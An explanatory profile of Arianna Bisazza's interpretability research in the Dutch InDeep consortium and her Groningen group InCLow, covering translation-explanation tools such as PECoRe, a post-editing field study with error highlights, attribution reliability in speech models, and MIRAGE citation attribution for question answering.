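# Arianna Bisazza's work in the Dutch InDeep interpretability consortium and the InCLow group at Groningen

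## The InDeep consortium, the Groningen group and Bisazza's place in each

Arianna Bisazza is an associate professor of computational linguistics at the University of Groningen, where she founded and leads the research group InCLow. She is also one of nine principal investigators of InDeep, a Dutch consortium that studies the inner workings of neural networks for text, speech and music. These networks learn a task from large numbers of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. According to InDeep's *Members*, she aims to find the built-in limits of current language models and to design methods that can adapt to the variety of the world's languages.

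Bisazza came to this work from machine translation. She took her doctorate at the University of Trento in 2013, and worked at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, and at the University of Amsterdam before moving to Leiden. Her Leiden University profile, *Arianna Bisazza*, describes her main goal as better translation for "challenging language pairs". A pair is challenging when the two languages build or order their words very differently, or when few translated texts exist to learn from. A 2021 paper she wrote with Ahmet Üstün and Stephan Sportel, listed among the representative works on the University of Groningen's *Publications*, deals with languages that use word endings to mark who did what to whom and leave the word order free. In 2016 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) gave her a Veni, its personal grant for early-career researchers, and by the autumn of 2019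 she was teaching in Groningen.

Her first work on interpretability also dates from 2016. With Ke Tran and Christof Monz in Amsterdam, she built the recurrent memory network, a language model with an added memory component that lets researchers see which recent words the model uses to predict the next one. InDeep counts it among the first neural language models modified to make them easier to interpret. In 2018 the three published *The importance of being recurrent for modeling hierarchical structure*, on whether a network that reads a sentence word by word is better at keeping track of phrases nested inside other phrases.

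### What it means to interpret a network

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but there are millions or billions of them and none is labeled.

The English word "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but Italian requires a masculine or feminine form. If a system translates "The doctor lost her keys" as "La dottoressa ha perso le chiavi", a researcher can ask why it chose the feminine.

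Feature attribution scores each English word by how much it contributed to "dottoressa". The crudest method is to remove the words one at a time and see how far the probability of "dottoressa" falls. Subtler methods use the network's internal calculations to work out how sensitive the output is to each word. Both give a kind of heat map over the sentence, on which "doctor" and "her" might stand out.

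Probing looks at the network's internal states. A researcher collects the numbers that the network computes for "doctor" in many sentences, labels each case with the doctor's gender, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the numbers. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the numbers contain information about gender, though the network may not have used it to produce "dottoressa". In 2016, Willem (Jelle) Zuidema, who leads InDeep, and his students introduced a form of this method called diagnostic classification. Bisazza and Tump published a probing study in 2018.

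If the attribution scores single out "her", the explanation is highly plausible, meaning that it agrees with the reasons people would give. An Italian speaker defending the feminine form would point to the same word. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what caused the output, and a researcher can test it by changing "her" to "his". If the system still writes "dottoressa", then "her" was not what produced the feminine form. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a system relied on an accidental association between lost keys and women, an explanation that singled out "keys" would be faithful, but no Italian speaker would accept it. Asking users whether an explanation looks right therefore tests only its plausibility.

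### The consortium

InDeep began as an application entitled "Opening the Black Box of Deep Learning for Language, Speech and Music". NWO funded it through a programme for large consortia in which universities work with companies and public organisations. Twenty-one consortia received more than 93 million euros in that round, including 12 million from their own partners. The University of Groningen's announcement of 8 December 2020, *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020), puts the project's share at 1.9 million. The consortium's own description, InterpretingDL's *InDeep*, gives 2 million, which is probably the same sum rounded, plus contributions in kind from the partners.

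Zuidema, of the University of Amsterdam, was the leader, according to the text of Groningen's announcement, though the headline alone suggests it was Bisazza. Universities tend to put their own people first, and the ILLC, the Amsterdam institute where Zuidema works, reported the same award as news about three of its own members and didn't mention Bisazza.

The nine principal investigators come from five universities: Amsterdam, Tilburg, Groningen, Radboud University in Nijmegen and VU Amsterdam. Zuidema has long been interested in how brains handle language, and he had worked on neural networks for grammar since 2008, before most of the field took them up. At Tilburg, Afra Alishahi builds computer models of how people acquire language, and Grzegorz Chrupała studies models that learn from speech and images. Both helped to organise the first BlackboxNLP in 2018, a workshop that InDeep describes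 as the first official venue for the analysis of neural networks for language. Antske Fokkens, a professor at VU Amsterdam, works on method, in particular on whether other researchers can reproduce published results and on what accuracy scores can hide. She and Lisa Beinborn supervise Jonathan Kamp's doctoral research, which bears on plausibility because, according to VU Amsterdam, it compares feature attribution with the parts of a text that people regard as explanations. The other investigators are Tom Lentz and Louis ten Bosch, who work on speech, Iris Hendrickx, who works on text mining, and Ashley Burgoyne, a musicologist.

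Bisazza works on translation within InDeep. She was the main supervisor of Gabriele Sarti, whose project in the consortium was on making translation systems more transparent to the professionals who correct their output.

The partners outside the universities include the telecom company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte, the research organisation TNO, Chordify (which works out the chords of a song from a recording) and muZIEum, a museum in Nijmegen about blindness and sight. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and a Dutch foundation for open speech technology were on the list in December 2020 but are not on InterpretingDL's later list.

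The consortium groups its applications by the purpose of the explanation. In justification tasks, the explanation gives the user feedback, as when a system that searches legal or medical documents shows why it selected a passage. In augmentation tasks, researchers use interpretability techniques to improve a network's performance by adding knowledge from outside deep learning. Examples include machine translation and music recommendation. Interaction tasks give the user some control. The system provides readable information about how it is operating, and the user's response influences the network's internal states. Examples could include machine-assisted translation and a speech recogniser that people help adapt to a regional accent.

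These tasks put different demands on an explanation. In document search, an explanation can satisfy its reader but misdescribe how the system works, without anyone noticing. But if a user steers a translation system based on a wrong account of how it works, the steering will probably not do what the user wanted. Translation therefore gives the consortium a practical check on its methods that document search does not.

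InDeep teaches as well as doing research. Its *Events* page lists a masterclass on explaining large general-purpose models in November 2023, consortium meetings in Amsterdam and Groningen in 2024, and a tutorial on interpreting speech models at the Interspeech conference in Rotterdam in August 2025. In December 2025, Sarti, Zuidema and Fokkens gave a further masterclass, at Deloitte, which covered topics including the trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easily people can follow it.

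### Has InDeep ended?

InterpretingDL planned for InDeep to run from mid-2021 to mid-2026, and the University of Groningen's *Research projects* gives the same years. But VU Amsterdam lists the project as active from 1 September 2021 to 31 August 2027.

The most likely explanation is that InDeep was extended by about a year, though VU Amsterdam gives no reason for its date, which could apply only to the VU's share of the work. Two other facts suggest that the whole consortium was extended. Sarti was the first of InDeep's doctoral candidates to finish when he defended his thesis on 11 December 2025, so the others were still working with half a year of the original plan left. The consortium also organised a public event for autumn 2026, after the planned end. This is inferred from dates, and a formal decision by NWO would outweigh it, but InDeep is more likely to be still running than closed.

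InDeep's *What if… we want to maintain control over AI?* was an evening event in the Amsterdam University Library on Friday 9 October 2026 about how citizens can regain a sense of control over AI. Its five sessions included a panel on whether strict regulation of AI companies is good or bad for Dutch citizens, a lecture on AI and geopolitics by Paul Verhagen of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, and a discussion of copyright with a lawyer from the music rights organisation BumaStemra. Jaap Jumelet, a postdoctoral researcher at Groningen, was to lecture in Dutch on what AI does to creative work. The lecture was to cover why the models need so much data, why artists and writers are angry that companies used their work without permission, and why it is technically so hard to trace whose work went into a given AI product. The University of Amsterdam's *Creatives at Risk* (2026) is the listing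 for the same lecture in the university's alumni week calendar.

Both announcements predate the evening, so they show what InDeep planned but not whether the event took place. Registration through the alumni office was already full, so a cancellation is unlikely.

### InCLow

InCLow stands for Interpretable, Cognitively inspired, Low-resource Language Models, where "low-resource" refers to languages with little digital text for training models. The group is part of GroNLP, the larger computational linguistics group at Groningen. InCLow says it studies how to build language technology that people can depend on in many languages, and what researchers can learn about human language in the process. The second question is unusual for a group that also builds tools. It means a network's failure on Turkish grammar, for example, can count as a result about language and learning as well as a fault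 to repair.

Bisazza founded the group, but its website gives no founding year. It was using the name InCLow by August 2025, when it announced eight papers for one of the field's main conferences and that conference's partner journal. She had already been supervising doctoral students in Groningen for years, so much of the team probably joined before the group adopted the name.

InCLow's *Arianna Bisazza* lists several sources of funding, including InDeep and LESSEN, a second national consortium, which works on chat systems that need little data. NWO gave LESSEN 4.6 million euros, according to the University of Groningen's *Consortium investigates the development of chat technology* (2022). Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam leads the consortium, and its partners include the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, the insurer Achmea, the Dutch police and, again, KPN. Bisazza also holds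 an NWO Vidi, a personal grant for more experienced researchers, for a project that looks to children's language learning for ways to improve models of low-resource languages. The China Scholarship Council funds two doctoral students whom she supervises with Tessa Verhoef of Leiden University.

LESSEN, like InDeep, was due to end in 2026, according to Text Mining and Retrieval Leiden's *Current projects*. The Vidi project should last longer, because its doctoral student, Padovani, was still in her first year in 2025. If so, the group's focus will shift towards language learning as the consortium money runs out.

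| Researcher | Project | Funder | Supervisors besides Bisazza | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriele Sarti | Interpretability for users of machine translation | InDeep | Malvina Nissim, Grzegorz Chrupała | Doctorate with distinction (cum laude), December 2025; then postdoc at Northeastern University, Boston |
| Jirui Qi | Multilingual models that answer from retrieved documents | LESSEN | Raquel Fernández | Doctoral student since 2023 |
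| Francesca Padovani | Language models and child language learning | NWO Vidi | Yevgen Matusevych | Doctoral student |
| Yuqing Zhang | Communication between simulated speakers | Probably China Scholarship Council | Tessa Verhoef, Gertjan van Noord | Doctoral student since 2022 |
| Yuchen Lian | How features common to many languages emerge between simulated speakers | Probably China Scholarship Council | Aske Plaat, Tessa Verhoef | Doctorate at Leiden, December 2025 |
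| Prajit Dhar | Interpretability of multilingual networks | Partly NWO Veni | Gertjan van Noord | Planned for 2019–2023 |
| Jaap Jumelet | Evaluation of models across languages | Not stated | Does not apply | Postdoc in 2026 |

InCLow's profiles *Gabriele Sarti*, *Jirui Qi* and *Yuqing Zhang* list their supervisors, and Padovani names hers on her own site. The University of Groningen's *Current PhD projects in Computational Linguistics* lists Dhar's project and its Veni funding. InCLow does not name the holders of the two Chinese scholarships, but they are presumably Lian and Zhang, because they are the two students Bisazza supervises with Verhoef and both work on the subject for which the scholarships were given.

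Sources also differ on how they list Lian's supervisors. Bisazza's own University of Groningen page, *Teaching and Supervision*, lists her as the main supervisor and Verhoef as co-supervisor. The thesis record on Leiden University's *Yuchen Lian* page lists Plaat first, then Verhoef, then Bisazza. Plaat is a full professor, and Dutch universities have traditionally required a full professor to be listed first, so the order may reflect rank more than who did the weekly supervision.

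Bisazza's page also lists four earlier doctorates. Bisazza and Christof Monz supervised Marlies van der Wees, Ke Tran and Marzieh Fadaee, who finished between 2017 and 2020. Ahmet Üstün, supervised by Bisazza, van Noord and Gosse Bouma, finished in 2023. Tran went on to Amazon, and Fadaee and Üstün joined Cohere for AI, the research laboratory of the Canadian company Cohere.

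## Machine translation that professional translators can inspect

Bisazza (2021) advertised the doctoral position that Gabriele Sarti later filled in *Salaried PhD position in Machine Translation/Interpretability, University of Groningen (NL)*. The student would work with a local translation company so that post-editors, the translators who correct machine output, could bring their own needs into interpretability research. The student might design translation models that are easier to interpret, look for unwanted biases, or add terminology lists to existing systems.

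A year into the project, *InDeep × NMT* (Sarti and Bisazza, 2022) set out a two-part plan. Sarti and Bisazza would first develop tools for feature attribution. They thought it essential to learn how attribution scores relate to different kinds of translation error, and to test whether the scores are faithful. They would then run a field study with professionals from the company GlobalTextware, logging keystrokes and possibly eye movements, to see whether the tools made post-editing quicker and more enjoyable. They had already asked some professionals for their views, and the promising ideas that emerged were warnings about poor sentences and control over style and terminology. Although neither idea involves explaining how the system works, the project moved towards both over the next three years.

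### First tools and first measurements

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) released *Inseq*, a Python library that applies feature attribution to models that generate text. Most earlier tools handled classifiers, which give one answer and so need one set of scores. A translation system produces one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it, so Inseq computes a separate set of scores for every output word. The team tested it on a system translating 49 Turkish sentences of the form "O bir ...", where "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it" and the blank is an occupation. The system used "she" in only five of the translations. Two of the three attribution methods gave the occupation more weight when one sex dominated it in American labor statistics.

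*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), the first study with translators, came out before Inseq. It had 18 professionals translate the same English texts into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian or Vietnamese, with three people per language. They sometimes worked from scratch and sometimes edited the output of Google Translate or mBART-50, an open multilingual system. Post-editing was faster in every language, with median speed gains from 10% (Arabic with mBART-50) to 119% (Dutch with Google Translate), but four of the 18 translators felt it had slowed them down.

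In *From Insights to Impact*, a later summary of his thesis, Sarti (2026) says that closely related languages gain a lot from machine translation and distant ones very little. This roughly fits the mBART-50 results but not the Google Translate ones, where Arabic translators gained 84% and Ukrainian translators 71%, although Ukrainian is related to English and Arabic is not.

### PECoRe: tracing a word back to its context

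Some words can only be translated with the help of an earlier sentence. French has a masculine "they" (*ils*) and a feminine one (*elles*), and a translator can't tell from "Are they at the hotel?" alone which to use. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, a method that finds the words in a translation that depended on earlier sentences, and then the words in those sentences that influenced them.

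The hotel question is their example. Suppose the sentence before it was "My sisters arrived last night", which the system translated as "Mes sœurs sont arrivées hier soir". (The sisters and all the numbers in this example are invented.) The system now writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?". Without the first sentence, it would have written "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?".

PECoRe first runs the system over the French question twice, with and without the earlier sentence. Both times it forces the system to produce the same words, "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?". Otherwise the two versions would differ in word order and there would be nothing to compare. For each word *y* it then calculates

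P_ctx(*y*) − P_no-ctx(*y*),

the word's probability with context minus its probability without.

| Word | With context | Without context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sont | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| elles | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| à | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| l' | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| hôtel | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Next it selects the words that context changed. A simple rule is to keep any word whose difference is more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average. Here the average is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the threshold is 0.45 and only "elles" exceeds it.

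In the last step, PECoRe looks for the cause by calculating how strongly the gap for "elles" responds to small changes in the network's representation of each earlier word, in the English and in its French translation. If "sœurs" scores 0.45, "sisters" 0.30 and everything else less than 0.10, the same kind of rule selects those two words, and PECoRe links each of them to "elles".

Subtraction is the easiest measure to follow, but the team also tried others. One of them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities of all the words the system could have written at that point, not just the one it wrote. It performed at least as well as the alternatives, so the team used it for the full method.

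They tested PECoRe on 250 translations of subtitles and 400 translations of sentences that researchers had written for the purpose, all from English to French. Annotators had marked which words needed context and where the clue was. Before the test, the team trained three translation systems to use earlier sentences. The larger of the two OpusMT systems went from 16% to 83% correct on the subtitles, but it still got about 25% right without the context. Many of those correct answers were masculine pronouns, which the system writes by default. A correct pronoun is therefore weak evidence that a system used the context.

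The first two steps matched the annotations well on the translations that needed context, but less well on the full set, especially where the problem was an ambiguous noun or verb. Tracing the cause was harder, and results varied a lot from sentence to sentence. They got worse when PECoRe started from the words it had selected itself instead of the annotators' words. The drop was largest for attention weights, a part of the network's calculations that researchers often read as an explanation.

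These scores measure plausibility because they compare results with what people marked. The first step also has some claim to faithfulness, more than the tracing step does, because it removes the context and records what happens.

PECoRe was more revealing on ordinary, unannotated text. In one English Wikipedia passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. In the next sentence, the system referred to the royal pair as "elles", the feminine "they", and PECoRe traced the error to "foule de femmes du marché", the mob. Without context, the system had correctly written "ils". In another passage, a score of 26-00, which the system had translated as "26" without context, became "26:00" because the previous sentence gave a starting time of 10:00. A later method, MIRAGE, adapts PECoRe to show which documents a model's answer drew on.

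### QE4PE: do highlighted errors help editors?

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues published the field study, *QE4PE*, in 2025. They tested whether post-editors work better when words that are probably wrong are highlighted, as word-level quality estimation is meant to do. They recruited 42 professionals through two companies, including Global Textware, which was part of the original plan. Half worked from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. For each target language, three people prepared the material, twelve edited it and six judged the results.

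The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, which the team translated with NLLB 3.3B, an open system. The 24 editors in the middle group all corrected the same translations, under one of four conditions:

- **No highlights.**
- **Human consensus.** The three preparers had corrected the texts first. The study highlighted whatever at least two of them had changed.
- **A trained model.** XCOMET, which has learned from errors that people marked, chose the highlights.
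- **The translation system's own uncertainty.** The team recalculated each word's probability ten times, each time with random parts of the network switched off. If the probability swung widely, they highlighted the word.

The researchers used a trial round to classify the editors as fast, average or slow, then assigned one of each to every condition in each language. This balanced speed across conditions but left only three editors per condition in each language, a small sample that matters for almost all of the study's findings.

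No kind of highlighting made editors consistently faster, and speed depended much more on the editor. The team also compared editors' work with highlights to a final round without them. Two thirds of those who had worked with highlights had been slower with them on medical texts, by up to a factor of two, and the same share had been faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The team's explanation is that editors stop to check a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post. This is plausible, but the final round contained only two medical documents, with 257 words in total.

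The paper seems to contradict itself on Italian. The text reports that highlights significantly increased editing speed, but the statistical model behind that claim predicts editing time, and its coefficients for Italian with highlights are positive, which would normally mean slower editing.

The Italian editors with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while the Dutch editors with highlights changed about a third less than those without. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part. Individual habit looks like the simpler explanation. Of the three Dutch editors without highlights, one changed 2% of the characters in the medical texts and another changed 19%.

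**Quality.** The judges marked the remaining errors in a sample of 148 segments, most about a sentence long, and scored each segment out of 100. Post-editing raised the scores under every condition. The resulting scores were similar across conditions, but the error counts differed more. Before the study, the team also planted 13 serious errors, such as a wrong number or a missing "no", to see who would catch them.

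| Condition | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited translation | – | – | 55 | 39 |
| No highlights | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Human consensus | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained model | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| System's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

The planted errors are the best evidence in favor of highlights, since editors with highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of them. But marking the errors may not explain the whole difference. The consensus highlights did not mark one garbled acronym in either language, yet editors who saw those highlights still corrected it 58% of the time, while editors without highlights never did. Highlights may make people more watchful in general, or that group may have had more careful editors. With six people per condition, it's hard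 to tell.

The results for major errors show no clear pattern. Editors who saw consensus highlights left far fewer major errors in Italian but more in Dutch. Editors who saw highlights based on the system's own uncertainty left the fewest in Dutch, but in Italian they left more than twice as many as editors who had no highlights.

Most editors found the highlights reasonably accurate but not useful. They did not think the highlights had made them faster, improved their work or shown them errors they would have missed, although the results for the planted errors suggest that the highlights did reveal some they would have missed. One editor called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Editors who worked with consensus highlights were hardly more positive than the rest, and only one of them said the highlights had made the job easier.

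### Why more accurate highlights need not help

Poor highlights probably don't explain this result. The consensus highlights came from three professionals correcting the same text, and software is unlikely to do much better than that soon.

A post-editor is responsible for the whole text, so as long as the highlights miss some errors, the editor has to read every sentence and a highlight saves little time. Some editors told the researchers they had started ignoring the highlights for this reason. Editors would still have to read every sentence if the highlights caught 90% of serious errors instead of 65%.

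A highlight also shows where something may be wrong but not what, and often nothing is wrong. Even with consensus highlights, editors changed only 37% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 26% in Dutch, though some of the unchanged characters were in words where only the ending needed fixing. The uncertainty method flagged all 13 planted errors, but editors who saw its highlights fixed 60% of them. One of the 13 reversed a medical finding by deleting a negation. The method highlighted it in both languages, but only a third of the editors corrected it, compared with half of those who saw no highlights.

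Professionals also find many of the problems on their own. The highlights in different conditions overlapped by only 15% to 39%, but the editors' changes agreed on 73% of the characters. Sarti and colleagues propose adding a suggested correction to each highlight, which would at least show the editor what the supposed problem is.

Large language models have since surpassed NLLB 3.3B, so the error counts come from a weaker system than translators would use today. The argument about responsibility should still apply, because an editor who signs off on a text has to read it however good the draft is. It is less clear whether highlights would be more useful on a better draft. Errors would be rarer and easier to overlook, but a larger share of the highlights could be false alarms.

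### When editors disagree about what is wrong

All of this assumes there is a fact about which words are wrong. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared 14 ways of finding errors across 12 translation directions. For part of the data, they had six professionals' corrections of the same text. Their main result is that with one person's corrections as the standard, the better methods are too close to rank, and which one scores highest can depend on who did the correcting. The ranking becomes more stable with several people's corrections.

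In the field study too, a highlight can match the consensus and still be wrong for an editor who would have left the word alone.

### Steering the style

The professionals whom Sarti and Bisazza consulted in 2022 had also pointed to control over style. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model translate novels in the style of a particular human translator. The obvious way is to put 20 passages by that translator into the prompt. Their alternative changes the model's internal state, which a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder breaks down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers find the features that are more active with the translator's passages than with ordinary machine output, and strengthen them while the model translates.

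The method matches the style about as well as the 20 examples do, without lowering translation quality and with less computation for each translation. The measure of style was a classifier that could tell two translators and a machine apart with 86% accuracy on average. Two people asked to tell human from machine translations of *Pinocchio* managed only about 60%, so the method may be reproducing differences that many readers wouldn't notice.

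### The thesis and the plan

Sarti brought these studies together in the thesis he defended in December 2025, which argues for what he calls "actionable" interpretability. He writes that researchers have learned a great deal about the insides of language models, but users rarely benefit. He proposes following a method from the network's internals to the method's intended users and measuring what happens to their work. Ivan Titov, an outside speaker at the workshop InDeep held before the defence, also addressed the topic in a talk entitled "Why Do Interpretability Research? From Frustration to Actionability".

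In April 2026 the European Association for Machine Translation gave the thesis its award for the best of 2025. The four candidates were very close in quality, according to EAMT (2026).

The case for actionable interpretability is stronger than the evidence that the thesis's own methods are actionable. The university's record of Sarti's thesis, *From Insights to Impact* (2025), describes the highlights as "helping translators work more efficiently while maintaining quality", but QE4PE found no consistent gain in speed. The large gains in DivEMT came from machine translation itself, without any interpretability method. The evidence in favour of the highlights is limited to the planted errors, and even there the groups were small. Still, Sarti tested the highlights with translators, and most interpretability research never reaches that stage.

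Much of the 2022 plan was carried out, including a toolkit, two studies with professionals, and the translation company's participation. Some of the 2021 ideas were not. The thesis offers ways to examine and steer existing systems instead of new interpretable ones, and it works on style rather than the terminology mentioned in the advertisement.

The plan was for translators to try out the attribution tools, and the biggest gap is that QE4PE didn't test them. Its highlights came from human corrections, a trained model and the system's uncertainty, and none of them showed an editor which words had caused the system's error. PECoRe can show this, but the field study didn't include it, so nobody yet knows whether an editor who sees "elles" linked to a mob of market women would correct it sooner.

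## Interpreting speech models and multilingual question answering

PECoRe could link "elles" to a mob of market women because text is already divided into words, so a researcher can identify the one that mattered. Speech is harder to interpret because a typical speech model receives 16,000 numbers per second of recording, with no markers between words. Gaofei Shen of Tilburg University led three studies of such models, with Alishahi, Chrupała and Bisazza. In Groningen, Jirui Qi led most of the group's separate work on multilingual question answering, with Bisazza and Raquel Fernández of the University of Amsterdam.

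### What speech models pick up

In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) probed speech models, some also trained on images, for information about sentence structure. They found the most of this information in the middle layers, and it was more explicit in models with more parameters.

*Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* (Shen, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) examines whether speech models encode tone, the pitch pattern that can turn one word into another in Mandarin and Vietnamese. Even models trained only on languages without tone encoded it to a significant degree. The models behaved much like human listeners in tests of tone and consonant perception, but they did not develop in the same way.

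### Does an attribution come out the same twice?

Feature attribution is meant to show what a model uses to reach a decision, which neither of the studies above does. In the InDeep study *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether feature attribution gives the same result when repeated, which they call reliability. Reliability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a method can be wrong in the same way every time, but a method whose results change at random can't be faithful.

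The team took wav2vec2, a model that had already learned general patterns from speech, and trained nine copies of it on each of three tasks. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The tasks were to tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman, to tell which of 40 speakers was talking, and to identify the action, object and location in a spoken command. In "turn on the lights in the kitchen", these are "turn on", "lights" and "kitchen". On average, the copies got at least 99% of the test recordings right on every task.

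To measure reliability, the team took the 20% of a recording that scored highest in one copy and counted how much of it was also in the top 20% of another copy. Over *N* recordings, the agreement between copies *i* and *j* is

(1/*N*) Σ |top(*A*ᵢ) ∩ top(*A*ⱼ)| / |top(*A*ᵢ)|,

where *A*ᵢ and *A*ⱼ are the attribution scores in the two copies. Two seconds of speech make 100 frames of 20 milliseconds, so each copy has 20 top frames, and if 9 of them coincide the agreement is 45%. Random scores would give about 20%. Nine copies make 36 pairs, and the team reported the median.

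They tried four attribution methods. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and Integrated Gradients adds up that sensitivity as the input changes from silence to the full recording. Feature Ablation silences one piece at a time. LIME silences random combinations of pieces and estimates how much each piece contributed. The team applied all four to the raw sound wave, to a spectrogram (which shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time) and to the output of the network's first layers.

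Most combinations scored below 60%. Integrated Gradients generally did best but did not pass 50% on most tasks, and LIME was often barely better than chance. The highest score, about 70%, came from Integrated Gradients on the output of the first layers in the man-or-woman task, and it varied widely between pairs. Averaging the scores over whole words afterwards did not help, which surprised the team because averaging normally reduces noise.

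Silencing whole words from the start instead of tiny slices did help. It made agreement on the commands much higher, though less so for locations than for actions and objects. The team found no consistently reliable combination for recognising speakers and their gender.

Shen and colleagues think the slices are probably the problem. Ten milliseconds of sound hardly affect the output, and neighboring slices carry almost the same information, so the effects are tiny and noisy. A command depends on a few words, so the copies can't differ much once those words are silenced. But a voice runs through the whole recording, and different copies may rely on different clues to it.

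That last explanation is a problem for the measure, because even a perfect attribution method should give different results for two copies that recognise a voice by different clues. Because the copies are so accurate and agree so often, the team assumes that they use comparable clues. But on the few recordings where at least one copy got the speaker's gender wrong, the copies' agreement was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low scores for voices may therefore be partly due to differences between the copies rather than to the attribution method.

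The result for commands is more solid. Averaging over words and silencing words both give one score per word, and both were applied to the same copies and recordings. Only silencing gave high agreement, and differences between the copies can't explain that.

### MIRAGE: from an answer back to its documents

Qi's doctorate is part of LESSEN, which is listed as a funder in the acknowledgments of all the question-answering papers below. Much of this work concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. Users of such systems want to know which document an answer came from.

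A model that answers questions from retrieved documents can be asked to add citations as it writes, but these are also generated text and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. Another option is to have a second model check which documents support each sentence, but a document can support a sentence that the first model wrote from memory. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed using the answering model's internals instead. Their method, MIRAGE, extends PECoRe from translation to question answering. Qi and Sarti led the study jointly, one funded by LESSEN and the other by InDeep.

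One of their examples is a question about how a library's bar code sets off the alarm. The first retrieved document explains that staff "desensitize" a book when someone borrows it. The model answers that a borrowed book won't trigger the alarm because the library has "desensitized" it.

MIRAGE first finds the answer words that depend on the documents. It runs the model over the same answer with and without the documents and measures how much the probabilities shift at each word, as PECoRe does with earlier sentences. A word like "desensitized" should score high because it is hard to predict without the document, while "the" should score close to zero. MIRAGE keeps the words that score above a threshold.

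Next, MIRAGE attributes each of these words to particular words in the documents, again using PECoRe's test of sensitivity to small changes. It tests the gap between the probability of "desensitized" and that of the word the model would have written there without the documents, say "scanned" (an invented alternative). It keeps the three document words with the strongest effect, or the top 5%. It then adds a citation to the sentence for each document that contains those words. Here it cited the first document, while the model's own answer had no citation at that point.

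The team compared MIRAGE with human judgments, using short answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu for which annotators had judged whether each document supported the answer. MIRAGE's results matched the annotators' judgments 83% of the time on average, or 87% after the team tuned its threshold on 142 annotated examples. A much larger model built only to check support reached 84% when the team translated everything into English. Without translation it reached 68% overall and 34% in Bengali. MIRAGE requires the answering model to reproduce the annotated answer, which happened in only 1,144 of 4,720 cases, so the test covers only those.

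For longer answers in English, the team compared MIRAGE with the citations that two chat models, Zephyr and Llama 2, wrote when asked. The models left more than half of their sentences without a citation.

| Model | Source of citations | Precision | Recall | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
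| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE is clearly better for Zephyr. For Llama 2, it finds more of the support but also adds more bad citations, so the overall gain is small. Both are 7-billion-parameter models not trained to cite. Current models are much better at following instructions, so the gap has probably narrowed, but that wouldn't mean their citations show what caused the answer.

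The support-checking model also did the scoring here, and it makes mistakes. In another answer to the library question, Zephyr generated the claim that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms. The third document says only that the code stops the siren after a false alarm. Both Zephyr and the checker attributed the claim to that document, probably because the wording is similar. MIRAGE would have lost points for citing no document, even though that was the better answer.

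The case also shows a limit of MIRAGE, which looks for documents that influenced a sentence. Readers can use its citations to check a claim, but the claim can still be wrong because the model may have misread the cited document. MIRAGE also requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used with commercial models available only as a service. InCLow reports that Qi presented the method in April 2025 at KPN, a partner in both consortia.

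### Reasoning in the user's language

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is of little use as an explanation to someone who can't read it. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the reasoning has to be in the user's language. Qi led the study jointly with Shan Chen of Harvard, and Bisazza was one of two senior authors.

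They tested six open models in English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled four of the models from its R1 model, and the other two were from the Skywork-OR1 family. The questions came from a school mathematics set (MGSM), a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA).

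Telling the models which language to reason in often failed. On the competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model nearly always reasoned in English when told to use French, and mostly in Chinese when told to use Japanese. So the team wrote the start of the reasoning themselves. Right after the marker that opens it, they inserted "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into the requested language. The model then usually continued in that language.

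| Model (32 billion parameters) | Questions | Reasoning in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled | AIME | 46% → 98% | 26% → 17% |
| DeepSeek distilled | GPQA | 42% → 97% | 40% → 33% |
| DeepSeek distilled | MGSM | 94% → 99% | 70% → 72% |
| Skywork-OR1 | AIME | 33% → 96% | 45% → 30% |
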